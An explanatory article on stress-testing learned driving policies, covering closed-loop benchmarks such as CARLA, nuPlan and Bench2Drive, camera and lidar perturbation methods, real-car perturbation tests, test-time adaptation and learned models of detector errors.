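# Stress and robustness testing of learned driving policies

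## Learned driving policies and how a test run works

A learned driving policy is a trained neural network that chooses a vehicle's path, steering or speed from what it observes. To stress-test one, engineers run it under conditions that are worse or stranger than ordinary driving, such as a noisy camera, a delayed position signal, a fallen load on the road or a route many kilometres long. They then check whether the vehicle stayed on the road and hit nothing. Most of this work happens in simulators, where a crash harms nobody and engineers can repeat a situation with one thing changed. Some teams also stress-test policies in full-size cars on public roads.

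### What a policy takes in and puts out

At each short time step, a policy receives an observation and returns an action. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced a widely used driving simulator of the same name, defines the action as three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. The observation can combine camera images, depth maps, speed and GPS readings. Many newer policies instead return a short trajectory, which is a series of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds, and a conventional controller works out the steering and pedals.

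The policy also needs a route. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the rules for the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in that simulator. Each entrant receives a list of route points with commands such as "turn left at the intersection". Neighbouring points can be hundreds of metres apart, so the policy has to use its sensors to find the road between them. It may have up to eight cameras, four radars and two lidars (laser scanners that measure distance), plus satellite positioning, a motion sensor and a speedometer.

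An end-to-end policy is one trained system that turns such raw sensor data into a plan or a control command. It can still have separate internal stages. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the example of UniAD, a much-tested policy that detects objects, maps the road and forecasts traffic internally. UniAD counts as end-to-end because its training ties all of those stages to the final plan.

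Other planners rely on a separate perception system. They receive a list of objects, with the position, size, heading and speed of each road user, together with a map, and return a trajectory. The standard tests in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded city driving, give planners this kind of input. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, produced nuPlan's object lists after the drives, with software that used both earlier and later parts of the recording, so the lists are cleaner than those a car would have while driving.

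A
policy's input determines which stress tests make sense. Fogging a camera does not affect a planner that reads only a list of objects, but shifting or deleting objects in that list might. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added noise to the detected objects that matched the size of a live detector's errors, one learned planner's score fell from 0.67 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Object-list planners also take less compute to test because they need no rendered images, and *PlanT 2.0* (2025) relies on this to run its main experiments on long routes.

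### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test plays back a recording. For each frame, the policy produces a plan, and a program measures how far the plan is from what the human driver did. The plan has no effect on the next frame, which comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car, and the next image or object list shows the scene from the car's new position.

Closed-loop tests differ in how they treat the other traffic. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced that simulator's tasks, distinguishes a non-reactive version, in which other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, from a reactive one, in which they respond to the test car. Non-reactive traffic causes collisions that are not the policy's fault. For example, if the test car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. The 2024 reactive version gives other vehicles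 a simple rule for keeping their distance, while pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule with learned traffic models.

Feedback lets a small error grow. Suppose every plan points 2° too far to the left and the car travels at 10 m/s. In an open-loop test, the error stays the same size for the whole recording because each new frame puts the car back where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the car drifts about 35 cm sideways in the first second, and the next image shows the lane from a position the human never occupied. A policy that has learned to recover will steer back, but one that has not may produce worse and worse plans as the car moves further off course.

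This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those it encounters in a test. Policies that learn by imitating good human drivers are prone to it because good drivers rarely stray off course, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at junctions in *LaWanle*. A policy called garage planned a path that strayed more than a metre from the human driver's in 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human's recorded positions, and in 12% when it drove on from its own. Success rates differed much more. Four leading policies succeeded 86–95% of the time on turns from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans made from recorded frames. In closed-loop simulators, the same four passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the policy and the simulator, even though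 the rule for passing was more lenient.

Errors do not always compound, though. On one of the simulators, garage and three other policies passed 87–91% of straight stretches that were the same length as the turns, because a policy usually steers the car back when it drifts on a straight road.

nuPlan's own baselines point the same way. UrbanDriver, the learned planner from the noise test above, scored 0.90 in open loop and 0.67 in closed loop with reactive traffic. A hand-written planner that follows the lane and keeps its distance scored 0.30 and 0.76. The simulated traffic used nearly the same distance-keeping rule, which may have flattered the hand-written planner, but it also came out ahead, by 0.73 to 0.68, when the traffic just replayed the recording.

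### CARLA, nuPlan and Bench2Drive

CARLA renders its towns with a game engine, so it can generate the policy's camera images from any position the car reaches. An experimenter sets the weather, the number of cars and pedestrians, and a seed. The seed is a number that determines how the simulator places and moves the cars and pedestrians, so reusing it reproduces the same traffic.

The first CARLA experiments also show a distribution shift unrelated to accumulated error. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained an imitation policy in one town under four kinds of weather. On trips without traffic, it reached its goal 86% of the time in that town, 84% of the time there in unfamiliar weather, and 40% of the time in a second town. They attributed this to the training data, which included several kinds of weather but only one town. The policy is long obsolete, but the result still suggests that varying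 one condition in training, such as weather, may not prepare a policy for changes in another, such as the town.

nuPlan trades pictures for realism in the traffic. It holds 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and each simulation begins from a recorded moment. It does not redraw camera images once the car leaves the recorded path, which is why it suits object-list planners better than end-to-end ones. Geography matters here too: a version of UrbanDriver with only Las Vegas in its training data scored 0.57 there with reactive traffic and 0.18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

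*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) runs in CARLA and tests policies on 220 routes of about 150 m, each built around one difficult event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle or a crossing car running a red light. There are 44 kinds of event, with five routes for each in varying towns and weather. The benchmark comes with its own training data so that differences in score reflect the method rather than the amount of driving data collected. Because the training data cover the test towns, Bench2Drive provides little evidence about driving in unseen towns, as *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out.

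### Driving score and success rate

The two headline numbers on Bench2Drive are the driving score and the success rate. For a single route, the driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction:

driving score = route completion × p₁ × p₂ × …

Each infraction multiplies the route's score by a factor of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a car that completes 90% of its route scores 90 with no infractions, 63 after running one red light and 44.1 after running two. The benchmark's score is the average over all routes.

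CARLA's own competition, the CARLA Leaderboard, changed its scoring formula in March 2025. The penalty is now 1 / (1 + the sum of the infraction coefficients), with a coefficient of 0.4 for a red light, so the same three runs would score 90, about 64 and 50. The Leaderboard made the change because entrants had found that stopping partway through a route could score higher than finishing it. It advises against comparing scores from before and after the change.

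The success rate is stricter, counting only the share of routes that the car completes in the allotted time with no infractions. A car that finishes a route but runs one red light earns a driving score of 70 and counts as a failure. The two numbers can therefore differ widely. DriveAdapter, the best policy in the original Bench2Drive experiments, had a driving score of 64.22 and a success rate of 33.08%. Scores have since risen, and the top driving score on Bench2Drive's public ranking is 89.07.

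Open-loop tests are easier to run than closed-loop tests, but measuring only the distance from the human driver's path predicts the closed-loop driving score poorly. In Jia and colleagues' results, UniAD had less than half the average position error of a simpler policy, TCP-traj (0.73 against 1.70), yet its driving score was lower (45.81 against 59.90). TCP-traj had extra help in training from an expert driving program, but without that help it still scored 49.30, above UniAD.

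More elaborate open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's overall score and the Bench2Drive driving score, though it compared only eight policies and the two scores ranked some of them differently. For driving systems built on vision-language models, *DriveHierarchy* (2026) reports weaker correlations, from 0.42 to 0.66 depending on the skill tested. These results are consistent with the failed turns in *LaWanle*, because an open-loop score can separate good policies from poor ones across a wide field and still miss a weakness that the best policies share.

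In stress tests, open-loop results can understate or overstate how much a perturbation affects driving. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applied 72 camera and lidar perturbations to two driving systems, first checking their predictions alone, in open loop, and later letting them drive a real car. Some perturbations that barely changed the predictions still led to lane departures or collisions once the system was in control, while others badly degraded the predictions but had little effect on the driving. Open-loop tests are still used because, as *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open Loop End to End* (2024) argues, they use real recordings, which avoid the artificiality of a simulator and include traffic that is hard to recreate.

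### One stress-test run, step by step

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues turned the car by a few degrees as it entered a junction. Because this stress is so simple, the parts of a run are easy to see.

They first chose the scenario, which fixes the road, the route, the starting position and the other traffic. They used junction turns in simulators that reconstruct real drives. They then did the nominal run, which is the same scenario without the added stress. For the garage policy, they kept 17 turns that it passed in the nominal run, since testers cannot measure the effect of stress on a turn the policy already fails. They also confirmed that an "empty" intervention, which changed nothing, reproduced the stored run exactly. If a simulator still has some randomness, the tester has to repeat the nominal run to see how much outcomes vary without the stress.

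As the perturbation, they then rotated the car on the spot by 2°, 4° or 6°, depending on the severity level, and left everything else unchanged. As a control, they moved the car 5 cm sideways without turning it.

The simulator keeps a log during the run. The CARLA Leaderboard publishes a sample log for a 531 m route. It lists a red light the car ran and the point where the car left the assigned route, both with map coordinates, and shows that the run ended after 86 simulated seconds with 25.4% of the distance covered.

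Last, the tester applies the pass criterion, the rule for deciding from the log whether the run passed or failed. Gao and colleagues failed a run if the car caused a collision, left the drivable area, missed the turn, stalled or never reached the junction. They did not count running a red light as a failure, because they were studying turning. A log that passes under their criterion could therefore fail under Bench2Drive's success rule.

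With the rotation towards the inside of the turn, garage failed 1, 3 and 4 of its 17 turns at the three severity levels. The 5 cm shift caused one failure in 176 runs across three policies. These samples are small. The direction of rotation also mattered. Another policy, WA-JEPA, failed none of its 44 turns with the inward rotation but 14 of them with a 4° outward rotation, so testing only the inward rotation would have made it appear immune.

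### Stress tests, benchmarks and attacks

An ordinary benchmark ranks many policies on the same routes, while a stress test compares one policy's performance with and without stress. Bench2Drive's routes are difficult, but a low score on them doesn't show which part of the scene caused the trouble. To isolate the cause, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a stress test for robot arms, applies only one perturbation at one severity level in each run and keeps the original task, seed, goal and success check. *ICR-Drive* (2026) similarly tests policies that take instructions in words by rewording the instruction and leaving the environment unchanged.

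A deliberate attack uses a disturbance designed around the policy's weaknesses, such as a pattern of pixels computed to make that particular network misread a sign. A plain stress test uses disturbances that weather, worn equipment or other road users might produce, and testers set them before anyone knows whether the policy will fail. A successful attack proves that a failure exists but does not measure how often it would occur in ordinary driving. The two overlap, since some stress-testing methods also search for failures, but they search among situations that could plausibly occur.

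The stresses fall into three groups: inputs, surroundings and duration. Input stress alters the signals that reach the policy, such as camera images, object lists or position estimates. This group also includes faults in timing or in the commands sent to the wheels. Surroundings stress changes the world but leaves the signals intact, for instance by adding unfamiliar obstacles or traffic that behaves oddly. Duration stress lengthens the drive, from Bench2Drive's 150 m to, for example, the 12.4 km average of CARLA's official validation routes. Errors then have more time to build up and the car meets more events in one run, even if no single moment is harder.

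## Noise and damage in camera and lidar data

To test a policy against sensor damage, engineers run a program that corrupts clean camera images or lidar scans before the policy receives them. They choose the kind of damage and its severity. The program can run on recorded data, in a simulator or in a moving car.

### Damaging camera images

Gaussian noise imitates the grain in a picture taken in poor light. A camera image usually stores each pixel's colour as numbers from 0 to 255. The program adds a random amount to each number and cuts off anything that falls outside the range:

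new value = old value + n, where n comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

With σ = 30, a mid-grey value of 120 ends up between 90 and 150 about two-thirds of the time. With σ = 70, that range widens to 50–190, and about 7% of values reach the limits of 0 or 255.

Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. Averaging over a disc imitates an out-of-focus lens, and averaging along a line imitates movement. Glare programs brighten part of the image until the detail disappears. Rain programs draw streaks or drops over the scene, and occlusion programs cover part of it with black rectangles or mud-like blobs.

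Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image perturbation from earlier research and kept 32. They dropped those that could leave a human unable to drive from the picture, such as turning it upside down. A failure on such a picture would reveal nothing useful about the policy. Some they kept, such as swapped colour channels and black zigzag lines, have no obvious natural cause, so a failure under one of them does not point to a particular road hazard.

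### Damaging lidar point clouds

A lidar scan is a point cloud, a set of points that mark where laser pulses bounced off something. A program can remove points, move them or add false ones. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does all three to imitate fog, snow, rain, motion blur and strong light. It leaves out darkness because a lidar supplies its own light.

For *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi and Stocco joined Matthias Weil, also in Munich, to damage lidar scans in a moving car. They imitated fog, rain and snow with a simple rule for losing points. A point at distance d metres survives with probability

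P(d) = exp(−αd)

where α sets the severity. With α = 0.02 per metre, 82% of points survive at 10 m, 37% at 50 m and 14% at 100 m. A parked car 50 m away that normally returns 60 points would return about 22. Doubling α to 0.04 leaves it about 8. The program then adds false points close to the sensor, because droplets and snowflakes reflect some of the laser light straight back. Engineers call such false points ghost returns.

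The rule is crude but fast enough to use while driving. The car's lidar produces a scan every 200 milliseconds, and the simple snow program took less than 2 milliseconds per scan. Two snow programs based on detailed physics averaged 22 and 36 seconds per scan.

### How testers set severity levels

Lambertenghi and colleagues set their image scale by eye. They strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the strength just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. At level 5, a person can therefore barely understand the image. The levels do not measure how often such images would occur on the road, and level 5 blur is not necessarily as hard for a network as level 5 noise.

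Other teams base their severity scales on measurable quantities. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) matches its two fog levels to visibilities of roughly 500 m and 100 m. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives every pixel a damage value from 0 to 1 and reports the average as a percentage. Readers can then compare a mud splash with a dark image, although 30% damage in the sky matters less than 30% on the road ahead.

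The effect of Gaussian noise with a given σ depends on the scale of the data. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, add such noise to simulated lidar distances rescaled so that 1 represents the 50 m range. On that scale, σ = 0.1 would mean typical errors of 5 m, but the same σ would be imperceptible in an image with pixel values from 0 to 255.

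### A real car on a public street

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* provides the most direct evidence on how sensor damage affects driving. It reports tests of 41 camera and 31 lidar perturbations on two driving systems, both installed in the same Volkswagen Passat.

The camera system is a small end-to-end policy modelled on DAVE-2, a steering network from 2016. It turns each front-camera image into a steering angle while the car holds 20 km/h. Its training data came from 150 drives along the test street. The lidar system, Autoware Mini, uses a conventional algorithm to group nearby points into objects, then plans a path around them. Autoware Mini is not a learned driving policy, so its results are more useful for understanding damaged lidar data than for understanding learned driving.

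The street is a 450 m stretch of public road with a 30 km/h limit, three curves and no lane markings. Parked cars partly block the lane, so a small steering error can cause a collision.

The team tested at three levels:

- **Offline.** They damaged a 128-second recording of 3,840 images and 640 lidar scans, and compared each system's output with its output on the clean recording.
- **On the car's computers.** They replayed recorded data through the car's own hardware to see which perturbations ran fast enough. The limit was 33 milliseconds for an image and 200 for a lidar scan.
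- **On the road.** They damaged the live sensor data while the car drove itself.

Five camera perturbations, including simulated rain and fog, ran too slowly to use on the road. Separate programs for smoke and for drops on the lens were fast enough. Of the 36 camera perturbations that the team drove with, 15 made the car fail at least once. Sometimes the steering swung so wildly at the start that the run could not begin. In other runs, the car turned too little or too much in a curve or hit a parked car.

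### Where offline error failed to predict driving

The offline measure for the camera policy was the mean squared difference between its steering angles on clean and damaged images, in squared radians at the steering wheel. A value of 0.10 corresponds to a typical error of about 18°, and 2.66 to about 93°. The table compares this error, averaged over all severity levels, with what happened on the road.

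| Perturbation | Offline error | Road result at level 5 | Lower levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Wild steering at the start | Passed only level 1 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Turned too little in a curve | Failed 4 and 3, passed 2 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Finished | Not driven |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | Finished | Not driven |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Turned too much in a curve | Failed 4 and 3, passed 2 |
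| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | Finished | Not driven |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | Turned too much after 72% of the route | Passed 4 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route | Passed 4 |

The high-pass filter, which keeps edges and fine detail but removes broad areas of light and shade, shows the clearest mismatch between offline error and driving performance. Its offline error was an eighth of the error for raindrops, yet the car finished with raindrops and crashed with the filter. The filter's offline error also barely changed between severity levels, so the offline results gave no sign that the car would crash at level 5 but not at level 4. Excluding the last few metres, the car's average distance from its normal path was slightly smaller in the failed run than in the successful one.

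The crash also shows how much a result can depend on the route. Failures clustered at a few places, one of them near the end, and the high-pass run would have counted as a success if the route had been 5% shorter.

Offline error partly predicted failure on the road, with a rank correlation of 0.56 across perturbations and levels, where 1 would mean identical rankings. None of the five worst cases offline were among the five worst on the road, but this is weaker evidence because the 119 road runs average only about one per perturbation and level. With so few runs, many cases have the same failure rate, so the choice of the worst five is partly arbitrary.

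For lidar, the offline measure was the share of objects still detected after the damage, and its correlation with failure was weaker, at 0.40. Randomly thinning the scan reduced detections by about a quarter on average, yet the car finished the route even at the highest level of thinning. Impulse noise, which moves scattered points far out of place, reduced detections by less than 4%, but the car failed at all three levels. The team noticed that detected vehicles briefly vanished and reappeared during the road runs. An average over thousands of detections hides such gaps, but the planner may steer into a parked car that goes undetected at the wrong moment.

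Some runs reached the end with very unsteady steering. The team measured jitter as the average change in the steering command from one image to the next. A completed run with histogram equalisation, which spreads out an image's brightness values to raise contrast, had a jitter of 13.1, compared with 2.7 for zigzag lines. The histogram equalisation run also strayed further from the normal path than almost any other completed camera run.

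High jitter did not reliably precede failure at the next level. With black rectangles over the image, the car finished at level 2 with a jitter of 10.5 and failed at level 3. With pixelation, it finished at level 4 with a jitter of only 3.5 and failed at level 5.

### Starting at the highest severity

Road runs are expensive, so the team tested each camera perturbation at level 5 first. If the car finished, they moved on to the next perturbation. If it failed, they lowered the level one step at a time until it passed. As a result, they tested 21 of the 36 camera perturbations only at level 5 and assumed that the car would cope with levels 1 to 4.

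The assumption that level 5 is the hardest setting is reasonable for most perturbations, since about three-quarters of the camera perturbations produced steadily larger offline errors as severity rose. But with an edge-drawing filter, offline error fell as severity increased, so level 5 was the mildest setting for the policy. With simulated lightning and zigzag lines, offline error peaked at a middle level. The team ran driving tests with these three perturbations only at level 5, which was not the worst level offline for any of them.

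One result partly supports the team's approach. Smoke caused its largest offline error at level 4, but the car finished at level 4 and failed at level 5. Offline error doesn't reliably predict failure, so an offline peak at a middle level doesn't prove that the car would have failed there. But testing stopped at the first pass, so the procedure could not have found failures at lower levels.

A second problem is that a car can pass a single run by chance. When the team later drove the same camera policy three times on a wet road, it finished once and failed twice. A single run might have made the wet road look harmless. The same could be true of some perturbations that the car passed in a single run at level 5. The team's claim that the car succeeded at all intensities of three lidar perturbations also rests on one run each, at the top level.

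Testing the missing camera levels would take 84 more runs, each with just over a minute of driving at 20 km/h. Even a random sample of these runs, with a few repeats, would show how often the assumption fails.

### Training on perturbed images

The road-test study also used the perturbations to train a more robust policy. It added one damaged copy of every training image, with the kind and severity of damage chosen at random, roughly doubling the training set. It then compared the original and retrained policies in real conditions, with three runs per policy in each condition.

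| Condition | Original policy: runs finished | Retrained policy: runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In low sun, the original policy hit something in every run, twice within the first 14% of the route. The retrained policy finished all 15 of its runs. In ordinary conditions, it also steered more steadily and stayed closer to the normal path.

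The difference of 12 finished runs against 1 in the four difficult conditions is too large to put down to luck. How far the benefit extends is less certain, because both policies drove the street they had trained on and the training perturbations included artificial raindrops and glare. Some of the gain may also have come from the extra training itself, since the retrained policy drove better even in normal conditions and was not compared with a policy given the same amount of extra training on clean images. Still, training on the artificial images helped even though they were often poor imitations of real mud or sunlight.

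### A driving model that writes out its reasoning

Some newer policies produce a sentence about the scene along with a path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested one of these, Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that plans 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation, such as that it is slowing down because the car ahead is braking. They ran it in open loop on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean data and then with eight kinds of damage.

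| Condition | Average path error | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% |
| Dark (40% brightness) | 2.06 m | 39.0% |
| Bright (160% brightness) | 2.06 m | 31.9% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% |

The path error, which is the average distance from the path the human drove, rose by only 15% under the heaviest noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the error as rising roughly linearly with σ, by about 5 cm for every 10 units, but the last step, from 50 to 70, added about twice as much as either earlier step. Extending the line beyond σ = 70 would probably underestimate the error.

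The explanations changed far more. In one scene, the model stopped mentioning the car ahead and wrote that nothing needed its attention. The wording was as confident as before, so a passenger could not have told from it that the camera image was poor.

Plans and explanations tended to change together. The plan moved an average of 4.1 m from the plan for the clean image when the explanation stayed the same, and 21.8 m when it changed. These figures appear to combine the differences at all 64 positions into one total, which makes the shifts look larger than they are. If so, the typical shift at each position was about half a metre in the first case and about 2.7 m in the second. The 5 m threshold that Priyadershi and Frtunikj use for an unsafe change would then be a typical shift of about 60 cm, much less than the multi-lane departure they associate with it.

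Part of the change may also have little to do with perception, because Alpamayo R1 picks its words partly at random. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fixed the random seed, but a tiny change in the image can still lead to a different word. Noise of σ = 10 had almost no effect on the average path error but changed 18% of the explanations. Running the clean images again with a different seed would show how many explanations change without any damage.

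They also considered using a changed explanation as an alarm. Across all eight conditions, the alarm caught 65% of the large shifts in the plan and went off falsely in 10% of the other cases. A car on the road could not use this alarm as it stands, because it has no clean copy of the image to compare with.

Smoothing the images with six standard filters before feeding them to the model brought no statistically significant improvement, and it tended to make plans worse when the damage was mild. Letting the model write its explanation was more useful. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj cut the explanation off, the average error over all conditions rose from 2.06 m to 2.33 m.

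Models that write their plans as text can also fail by producing output that isn't a usable path. Many tests leave these invalid answers out of the average, which makes the model look better than it is. Liao and colleagues divide the error on damaged data by the error on clean data and multiply the result by 1 plus the share of invalid answers. If the error rises from 1.0 m to 1.2 m and 10% of answers are invalid, the score is 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 instead of 1.2.

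### Damage to one sensor or both in closed loop

Tao and colleagues tested whether a car with both a camera and a lidar can fall back on the healthy sensor when the other fails. They ran the tests in CARLA on Longest6, a set of 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. For each route, they randomly chose one of eight camera faults and one of five lidar faults, then applied the camera fault, the lidar fault or both to every frame of the drive. The table gives driving scores averaged over three repetitions. Scores typically varied by 5 to 7 points between repetitions.

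| Policy | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 | – | – |
| Lidar only | – | 16.8 | – |
| Equal weight to both sensors | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Giving equal weight to the camera and lidar was no better than relying entirely on the damaged sensor. The policy mixed the bad data with the good and could not separate them again. TransFuser, a widely used policy that learns how to combine data from the two sensors, did much better, but its weights do not depend on whether a sensor is working properly.

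VG-SAF, designed by Tao and colleagues, estimates how unreliable each region of the camera image and lidar scan is, and reduces the influence of unreliable regions before planning. They trained it on data they had deliberately damaged, recording where the damage was. If mud covers one corner of the lens, the policy can then still use the rest of the image. VG-SAF detects some kinds of damage poorly. For example, a shift in the camera's colours barely raised its estimate of unreliability.

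VG-SAF's lead over TransFuser was largest, at 13.7 points, when both sensors were damaged. Part of that lead may come from VG-SAF's training, which used the same list of faults as the test, although the test's routes and random draws were new. The results don't include scores for undamaged sensors, so they rank the policies under damage but don't show how much the damage lowered each policy's score.

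### Adapting the model during the test

Policies normally stay fixed after training. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let the policy adjust a small fraction of its parameters while it runs, about 30,000 of 132 million for UniAD.

The method needs no human labels. At each step, it tries an adjustment that should make the policy's object detections more decisive and bring its previous plan closer to where the car actually went. It keeps the adjustment only if the previous plan would have matched the car's actual movement better, and otherwise restores the old values. The method relies on an estimate of the car's position, so errors in that estimate weaken it.

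Most of the experiments used recorded data or scored short plans, but Fang and colleagues also ran five policies in closed loop on ten Bench2Drive routes, with Gaussian noise at the highest of five levels.

| Policy | Driving score, clean | With noise | With noise and adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 |
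| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 |

The noise changed the policies' ranking. SparseDriveV2, which was second on clean images, lost half its score, while TCP-traj lost only 2 points and rose from last to second. A tester therefore could not tell from a high score on an ordinary benchmark which policy would cope with noise.

Adaptation raised every driving score by 4 to 9 points, but it improved the success rate for only two of the five policies. SimLingo rose from 40% to 60% and TCP-traj from 20% to 30%, which on ten routes means two more successes for SimLingo and one more for TCP-traj. When Fang and colleagues tried several settings for a policy, they reported the best result, so the gains are larger than a user who had to choose a setting in advance could expect.

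The adjustments take time to work. On recorded drives with heavy noise, adaptation did not reduce UniAD's path error in the first five frames. It recovered about 17% of the accuracy lost to the noise in frames 6 to 10, and 27% by frames 31 to 35. The method can therefore help with a camera that stays noisy, but not with a flash of glare that lasts only a few frames.

### Fresh noise and lasting faults

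Most noise programs draw a new random pattern for every frame. This is realistic for the grain in a dark image, which changes from frame to frame. It is less realistic for mud on a lens, a cracked cover or a dead group of pixels, which hide the same part of the view for minutes or hours. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) shows a real example in which snow on a car's camera completely hides a stop sign. A new random pattern in each frame would probably leave the sign visible in some frames.

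The difference between constant and random errors matters because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, plans ten times a second and never corrects its course. If every plan points 1° to the left, the car is about 87 cm off course after five seconds. If each plan is 1° off to the left or right at random, the typical error is about 12 cm. A policy that uses several past frames can average out some of the noise that changes from frame to frame, but it cannot recover a sign that is missing from every frame.

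Fresh noise can also be harder for a policy to handle than a lasting fault. It makes detections flicker, which may explain some of the lidar collisions in Munich. A policy might cope better with a steady blind spot than with objects that keep appearing and disappearing. A test with fresh noise can therefore overstate or understate the harm from a lasting fault.

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* compares simulated raindrops with real ones. The original camera policy finished its route with simulated raindrops at level 5, the highest severity. With real raindrops, the same policy failed all three runs, after 35% to 61% of the route. The real-weather route was longer and the runs took place on different days, so the drops may not account for the whole difference. But the policy finished the longer route every time in normal conditions, so distance alone does not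 explain the failures.

Some of the 2026 tests come closer to simulating lasting faults. Tao and colleagues kept the same kind of fault for a whole route, though they note that real faults may last for different lengths of time. Fang and colleagues gradually reduced the contrast of recorded images over ten frames and restored it over the next ten. Adaptation still lowered the average path error by about 10%, but this was an open-loop test.

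Priyadershi and Frtunikj list the independent noise in each frame as one limitation of their test. For many perturbations, testers could easily address this limitation by running each scenario twice, once with a new pattern in every frame and once with the same pattern for the whole drive. The difference between the two results would show how much a lasting fault matters for that policy.

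## Faulty object detections, wrong position estimates, delay and control errors

Even with uncorrupted sensor data, a car can miss a cyclist, miscalculate its position, react too late or steer further than the policy commanded. Testers can create these faults without altering an image or lidar scan by editing the list of detected objects, adding an error to the position estimate, or delaying or changing a command before the car executes it.

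### Imitating a detector's mistakes

A detector is the network that turns camera or lidar data into a list of objects. It can miss an object, report one that does not exist, or get an object's position, size, heading or speed wrong. A perception error model simulates these mistakes by changing the true list of objects in a scene into one that a particular detector might have produced, so testers don't need to render camera images.

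The simplest error models add random errors of a realistic size to every object and delete objects as often as the detector misses them. Real errors depend more on the scene. A camera measures direction better than distance, so a camera-based detector may report the same car twice, at two distances along the same line of sight. It may also misjudge the headings of a whole row of parked cars together. A model that handles each object separately cannot reproduce these patterns.

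In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a network to reproduce an object detector's errors. They ran a detector on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded street scenes, and paired its output with the true objects and a map. From these pairs, the network learned a range of plausible error patterns for each object, described by 32 numbers that each have a mean and a spread. To create faulty detections, a program draws values from those ranges and the network converts them into a list of objects. The network processes all the objects together, so their errors can be linked, and it has 128 extra slots for detections of objects that do not exist.

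The team built such a model for each of three camera detectors. The gap between each model's precision and the real detector's was 15–32% smaller than with the best simpler model. For heading errors, a simpler model came slightly closer to two of the three detectors, although the team reports improvements on every measure.

### Searching for harmful detection errors

Hanselmann and colleagues then used the model to test a planner trained to imitate human drivers. The planner takes the detections, a map, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and plans the next three seconds.

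The plan led to a collision in 3.36% of scenes with the most typical error pattern for a detector called BEVFormer, and in 3.20% with BEVFormer's real output, so the error model was a fair substitute. A program then searched for worse patterns. Starting from the typical one, it calculated which small changes to the pattern's numbers would bring the planned path closer to another road user, made those changes, and repeated this up to 100 times. It could make up to five attempts per scene, each aimed at a different object. Every number had to stay within one, two or three standard deviations of its mean.

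| Imitated detector | Collisions, typical errors | Search within 1 SD | Within 2 SD | Within 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

BEVFormer had the largest relative increase, at 85%. The errors mostly affected the planner's speed, for example by making it accelerate in stationary traffic. The team suspects the planner had learned a bias towards driving straight ahead, which is what most driving data shows.

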